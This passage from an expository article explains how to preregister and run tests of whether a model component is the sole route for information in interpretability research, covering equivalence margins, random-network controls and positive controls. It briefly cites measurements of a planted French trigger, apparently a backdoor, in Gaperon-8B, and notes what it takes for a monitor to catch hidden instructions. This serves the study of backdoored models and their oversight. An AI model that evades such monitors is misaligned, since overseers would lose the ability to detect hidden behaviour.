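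A narrow edit can make a component look dispensable when a wider one would show that the model relies on it. Wang and Reid also tested Ouro-2.6B, which sends its input through the same 48 layers four times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact because later passes rebuilt the concept, a form of self-repair. Removing ten directions during the same pass left only 6 of them intact.

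In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space carries who did what to whom, such as whether the doctor treated the nurse or the reverse. They removed the ten most active lens directions at one layer and compared the harm on this task with the harm on a control task, which asked which person matched a professional description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the position of the person's name lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%. The harm was specific to roles, and removing ten random directions caused almost none. Qwen3.6-27B showed no role-specific harm. In Gemma-3-12B, removal harmed both tasks at that position and neither at the end of the sentence.

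Even Gemma-3-27B-IT still answered about three quarters of the role questions correctly after the edit, which covered only one layer and one position. The rest of the information could be outside the J-space. At the end of the sentence, classifiers identified the roles with 95–98% accuracy from the part of the activation outside the J-space, but with only 57–59% accuracy from the J-space, where chance is 50%. This does not prove a bypass, because a classifier can succeed on information that the model never uses, but it does show that holding the J-space fixed would leave most of the readable information about roles free to change.

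## What a preregistered test must fix and show

Whether the J-space looked dispensable depended partly on how many directions researchers removed. A researcher who tries several versions of a test and reports the one that fits the hypothesis can find a bottleneck that doesn't exist, even without meaning to. Preregistration aims to prevent this. Before running the test, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the procedure and the results that would refute the hypothesis, then stores the plan where nobody can change it unnoticed. Psychologists and social scientists took up the practice after many published findings failed to replicate.

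### Eight choices to settle in advance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a model's behaviour needs a stable internal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. A researcher testing the claim that one component is the only route for information has at least eight choices to make.

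| Choice | How a researcher could bend it later | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Test every head and report the one with the largest drop | The component, or the exact procedure for picking it |
| Layers | Move the claimed bottleneck to wherever the edit did most harm | Which layers have to pass |
| Replacement value | Keep whichever of zeros, averages and swaps gives the expected result | Every value to insert, and whether all must agree |
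| Prompts | Drop templates where the effect is weak | The templates, and how to make minimal pairs from them |
| Metric | Switch between accuracy and logits | The score, and the largest bypass effect that counts as none |
| Controls | Draw random components until one set does little harm | How many to draw, and how they match the tested component |
| Exclusions | Discard awkward prompts after seeing the patched output | A rule that uses only the input or the intact model's output |
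| Stopping rule | Add prompts until the result becomes significant | The number of pairs, or a method that allows repeated looks |

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much such choices matter when researchers look for the part of GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object. Its plan combined seven search objectives, 22 ways of replacing activations, two prompt variants, five random seeds, four metrics and three thresholds, for a total of 18,480 analyses. The flip rate, a measure of how often the claim changes from one analysis to another, was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on how the study grouped circuits by size. Leaving size out of the claim lowered the rate only to 0.57.

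For the stopping rule, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation of causal claims. Anytime-valid methods control the error rate no matter how often the researcher checks the results.

According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), setting a numerical threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. Such a threshold would have mattered for the French trigger, where Kulumba and colleagues took mitigation above 100% at every layer as confirmation of a serial bottleneck, although a sole route would give exactly 100%. If their plan had accepted only values between, say, 90% and 110%, anything above 110% would have counted against the claim.

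The plan must also separate what the study tests from what it assumes. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that patching studies often leave unstated, including that the targeted components account for all causal pathways and that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. In a bottleneck study, the researcher has to test both, because the first is the claim itself and assuming the second would hide one kind of backup.

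### What a random network can pass

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Uncorrected correlations and a simple classifier both appeared to find the reviewers' sentiment in the model's activations.

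They propose running the whole analysis on B networks with random weights as well as on the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In a test with 100 random networks, classifiers predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Random layers can pass on much of the information in the input words, so a classifier can succeed even if the network has computed nothing useful.

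Tests that use interventions can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which circuit searches and other causal methods also found explanations for random networks. They attribute this to overdetermination, where several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour, and recommend more targeted interventions.

A copy of the model with random weights is a useful control for bottleneck claims because it has the same architecture, and so the same built-in bottlenecks. A researcher could repeat the French-trigger swaps on such copies of Gaperon-8B and measure how far the whole output moves towards the corrupted run's output. If it moves nearly as far as in the trained model, the result comes from the architecture and the position of the last trigger token, with little contribution from training.

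### Choosing components on separate prompts

The head whose removal does the most harm on one set of prompts usually ranks first partly by chance. A researcher who measures its effect on the same prompts therefore counts chance variation as evidence that the head is necessary.

Dahiya and Blondin avoided this in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studied why Pythia models, early in training, prefer the wrong name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They tested every head on one set of prompts, ranked the promising ones on another, and then froze the list. For the official 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed the first step. In the final test, they replaced the listed heads' outputs with averages from sentences that repeated no name and shared no names or templates with the test sentences.

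The replacement raised the logit difference in all four models, by 0.18 to 0.80. In a separate swap, the heads' contribution followed whichever name the researchers supplied at the first mention, so the heads carry a name. Dahiya and Blondin call this one cause of the wrong preference. Freezing the list of heads protects against selecting heads that work only by chance, but the wrong name may also reach the output by other routes.

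The test must also compare the frozen set with random sets. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by what they attend to, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating ten random sets of heads in the same layers. Xu did this for four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. In the indirect object task, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B.

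Ten random sets are too few for a conventional significance test based on ranks. By the formula above, even a selected set that beats all ten gets a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. Xu instead reports ratios, which can exaggerate an effect when the random average is close to zero. Ablating five selected heads in OLMoE lowered accuracy by 18 points, 34 times the average for random sets, but that average was only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so it could easily have been zero or negative. The difference between the selected heads' effect and the random average, about 3.4 standard deviations, is more informative than the ratio.

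Matching by layer can also produce a destructive control. On a task about continuing sequences, the five heads selected in OLMo were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered performance by 80.5 points. Ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

Xu's results also affect how researchers should replicate a bottleneck claim. Evidence that a component is the only route for information in one model applies only to that model, and a head's layer and number don't identify the corresponding head in another. The plan should therefore register the procedure for finding the component, and researchers should repeat that procedure in each model.

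### Preregistered tests so far

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, preregistered a chain of experiments on a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. When the observed correlation and the true causal effect point in opposite directions, the model's answers follow the correlation, even though a classifier can read the causal structure from its activations. Xun wanted to find where the model holds this structure and then make the model use it.

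Before each experiment, Xun logged a hash of the thresholds, the evaluation sets, the decision branches and the exact sentence to publish for each outcome. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that the plan stayed the same, but Xun kept the log, so readers have to trust its dates.

| Registered question | Criterion | Result |
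|---|---|---|
| Can the experiment measure the behaviour? | At least 25 of 50 problems measurable | 11: failed |
| Do activations align across types of evidence? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.061–0.068: failed |
| Does transplanting activations restore the behaviour? | At least 50% restored at the best site | 89%: passed |
| Does a detector leave ordinary problems alone? | Fires on at most 2% of them | About 7%: failed |
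| Does the complete method correct the answers? | Remaining bias at most 0.08 | 0.382: failed |

The transplant worked, but only 48 of 608 problems met the conditions for testing it, so the result applies to a small and unusual group. The complete method used a detector to decide when to intervene, and the detector never fired in 2,400 runs on the problems that needed intervention. Xun first thought the intervention had disturbed the model without helping, but the records of individual runs showed that it had never happened.

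Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector. The bias fell to 0.264, still well above 0.08. The amended plan ruled out a follow-up experiment in that case, and Xun did not run it. The whole chain tested whether a site was sufficient to restore behaviour, not whether it was the only route.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) comes closer to the question of routes. A world model is a network that learns to predict how its environment changes. Vakalis built an environment in which the network could learn one variable either from single images or from changes over time. He or she measured how much the training loss rose without each route, and registered the prediction that the route whose removal raised the loss more would carry the variable.

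The prediction failed. Vakalis changed the environment so that the temporal route became more harmful to remove, but the network still took the variable from single images. The temporal route could have worked, because a network with only that route learned the variable well (R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The harm from removing a route therefore did not identify the route in use. Because the prediction was on record, Vakalis could not reinterpret the result as a success.

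The closest thing to a preregistered test of whether information has only one route is in He and Wu's study of small modular networks. Before testing their main models, they fixed the evaluation sets, the place to intervene and the metrics. They hypothesized that a message affects the receiving module's answer only by changing that module's memory queries. To test this, they gave the module a new message but restored its original queries. The hypothesis would have failed if the new message had still changed the answer. The original answer returned in all but one case, and a second set of new inputs gave the same count.

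Two searches of 2026 preprints found no preregistered test of a sole-route claim in a pretrained language model. There might be one in older work or in work published elsewhere.

### When a null result supports "no bypass"

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with zero effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reports such a result from a preregistered test of whether a flaw in some evaluation data changes how network features rank. Chen concludes only that the test "does not show" such a change, not that the rankings are unaffected.

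To support a claim of no bypass, the researcher has to show that the data are incompatible with any bypass large enough to matter. An equivalence test does this with an equivalence margin, the largest effect that the researcher decides in advance to count as no effect.

The numbers in this example are invented. Changing the source in the intact model changes the logit difference by 4.0, and the plan sets the margin at 0.4. For each minimal pair, the researcher holds the component fixed, changes the source and records how far the logit difference moves. The plan accepts "no bypass" on average only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.4 and 0.4. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against effects above 0.4 and one against effects below −0.4. The interval is

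average ± t × standard deviation / √(number of pairs)

where t is about 1.66 for 100 pairs and 2.02 for six.

| Invented experiment | Pairs | Average bypass effect | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Result for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.12 | Inside the margin |
| B | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.39 to 0.59 | Undecided |
| C | 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Inside the margin |

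In experiment A, the bypass effect is statistically significant but too small to count. In experiment B, the average effect is the same but not significant, and the interval is too wide to exclude a bypass of 0.5. If the true average is 0.10, the researcher would need about 36 such pairs for a 90% chance of passing the test.

Experiment C passes but should not. Suppose the source raises the logit difference by 1 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average change is zero, although the source affects every output. The differences between pairs are not measurement error, because a network that runs without randomness gives the same output every time it receives the same input. The plan therefore needs a second criterion for individual pairs, such as requiring at least 95% of them to lie inside the margin. Experiment A would pass comfortably if its values are normally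 distributed, but experiment C would fail because every pair would lie outside the margin.

The right margin depends on what the claim is for. If a tenth of the total effect is 0.4 logits, an effect of that size still multiplies the odds between two answers by about 1.5. That may be acceptable in an account of how a model usually works, but not for a monitor that has to catch every hidden instruction. In Gaperon-8B, about 5% of the trigger's effect remained after the swap with English words. The claim might pass with a 10% margin but would fail with a 2% margin, so a researcher who sets the margin after seeing the result can decide whether the claim passes.

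### Checking that the test could find a bypass

Finding no bypass is convincing only if the test would have found one that existed. A positive control checks this by running the test on a case where a bypass is known to exist. He and Wu had such a case in a model they had trained to forward answers, where the message affects the output without going through the queries. Restoring the queries in that model undid none of the 511 changed answers, which shows that the test that favoured a sole route in the main models can detect a bypass.

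In a pretrained model, researchers can plant a bypass to check that the test detects it. With the component held fixed, they add a little of the source information at another position and adjust the amount until the score moves by just over the margin. If the test misses this bypass, its other null results are not evidence that bypasses are absent.

Vakalis allows for this outcome explicitly. The tests that identify a route use a table of drop, preserve, floor and placebo checks, and the possible verdicts are single images, changes over time, both, neither, or "instrument failure". A bottleneck test could use the same four names for its own checks:

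- Drop: removing a component known to matter lowers the score.
- Preserve: a task that does not need the source information survives the intervention.
- Floor: with every known route closed, the source no longer affects the output.
- Placebo: replacing an activation with itself changes nothing.

Other preregistered studies also distinguish failed instruments from failed hypotheses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules survive a model's training, registered validity checks alongside its predictions. In one group of experiments, three predictions passed, three failed and two were unscoreable. The study counts unscoreable predictions as neither passes nor failures. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) stopped one stage before its planned interventions because a 7-billion-parameter model did not pass a strict screen of its behaviour.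 Intervening on a model that cannot do the task would not have provided evidence about how it does the task.

In Xu's study, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name higher in only 57% of indirect object sentences, whereas Wang's team had measured 99.3%. Xu concludes that the model cannot do the task. The two studies used different prompts, but a mistake in the prompts or the scoring could produce the same gap. If the plan had included a positive control, Xu would have had to explain the gap before continuing the analysis.

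### From results to a verdict

The table assumes minimal pairs and the hypothetical total effect of 4.0. The researcher reads the rows from the top and stops at the first one that fits.

| Verdict | Noising: loss on the clean run | Denoising: gain on the corrupted run | Effect of the source with the component fixed | Donor's answer | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument failure | Any | Any | Any | Any | The test misses a planted bypass, a self-swap changes the output, or the intact model cannot do the task |
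| General damage | Any loss, even above 4.0 | Little gain, or a further loss | Often small, because the output is poor either way | No more common than other wrong answers | An unrelated task or a random swap of equal size suffers as much |
| Unused | About 0 | About 0 | About 4.0 at every fixed value | Never appears | Passed |
| AND partner | About 4.0 | About 0 | Large with the component at its clean value | Appears only under noising | Passed |
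| Backup route present, always active | About 0 | About 4.0 | Large with the component at its corrupted value | Appears only under denoising | Passed |
| Backup route present, normally dormant | About 4.0 | About 4.0 | Large only with the component at zero or an average | Appears in both directions | Passed |
| One of several additive routes | Between 0 and 4.0 | Between 0 and 4.0 | Between 0 and 4.0 at every fixed value | Appears in some pairs | Passed |
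| Sole route | About 4.0 | About 4.0 | Within the margin at every fixed value | Appears in both directions | Passed |

The order matters because an intervention that simply breaks the model can pass the most important test. Changing the source then makes no difference to the output, just as it would if the component were the information's only route. Only the donor's answer and the controls can reveal the damage. Dahiya and Blondin found a clear case in the official Pythia model with 160 million parameters. At an early stage of training, they replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name with one from a sentence that had a different name there. The logit difference rose by 0.953, but a random vector of the same size raised it by 0.920, so almost all of the effect came from disrupting the original activation rather than from the new name.

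A sole-route verdict applies only to the prompts, fixed values and score in the plan. The plan also needs an "undecided" verdict, because some results will fit no row and some intervals will cross a boundary. Xun's amendment had separate labels for too little data and for patterns that matched none of the expected outcomes.

### Exploratory work and mistaken plans

A common objection to preregistration is that it suits exploratory work badly. Researchers rarely know which component to test before they have looked inside the model, and a plan written too early would stop them from following up on what they notice. Méloux and colleagues partly agree, since their framework excludes work that generates hypotheses.

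The objection is much weaker if exploration and confirmation are separate stages. For example, Mazaheri's exploratory screen singled out one component, which a later study could register and test on new prompts. The extra computing can be small, at least for small models. Xun's localisation and release experiments took 4.22 hours of computing on one consumer-class graphics processor.

In interpretability, unlike in clinical trials, a researcher can run the test privately, see the result and register the plan afterwards, because the model already exists. New prompts help only if nobody has tried them. It is safer to select the prompts after registration using a public random number, or to register a test on a model that its developers have not yet released.

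A preregistered plan can also be wrong. Xun set the detector's threshold on 40 calibration problems, where it raised no false alarms in validation, and then had to keep that threshold when the detector failed on the real problems. Fixing a bad choice in advance makes its failure visible but does not improve the choice. Researchers can still amend a plan if they date the change and make it before collecting the data it governs.

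*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when researchers merge models, is an example of this in practice. The researchers wrote the first five versions of their plan before they had any result about the models' internal states, and in later versions they added tests before running them. Of the fourteen original predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Readers can see which predictions came first and how confident the researchers were in each.

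When the claim is that a component is the only route from the source to the output, researchers can also reduce the risk by registering several reasonable versions of the test and requiring all of them to pass. The definition of a necessary bottleneck already requires the test to pass whatever value the researcher fixes the component at. If one version fails while its controls pass, the source has another route to the output, even if the other versions pass.
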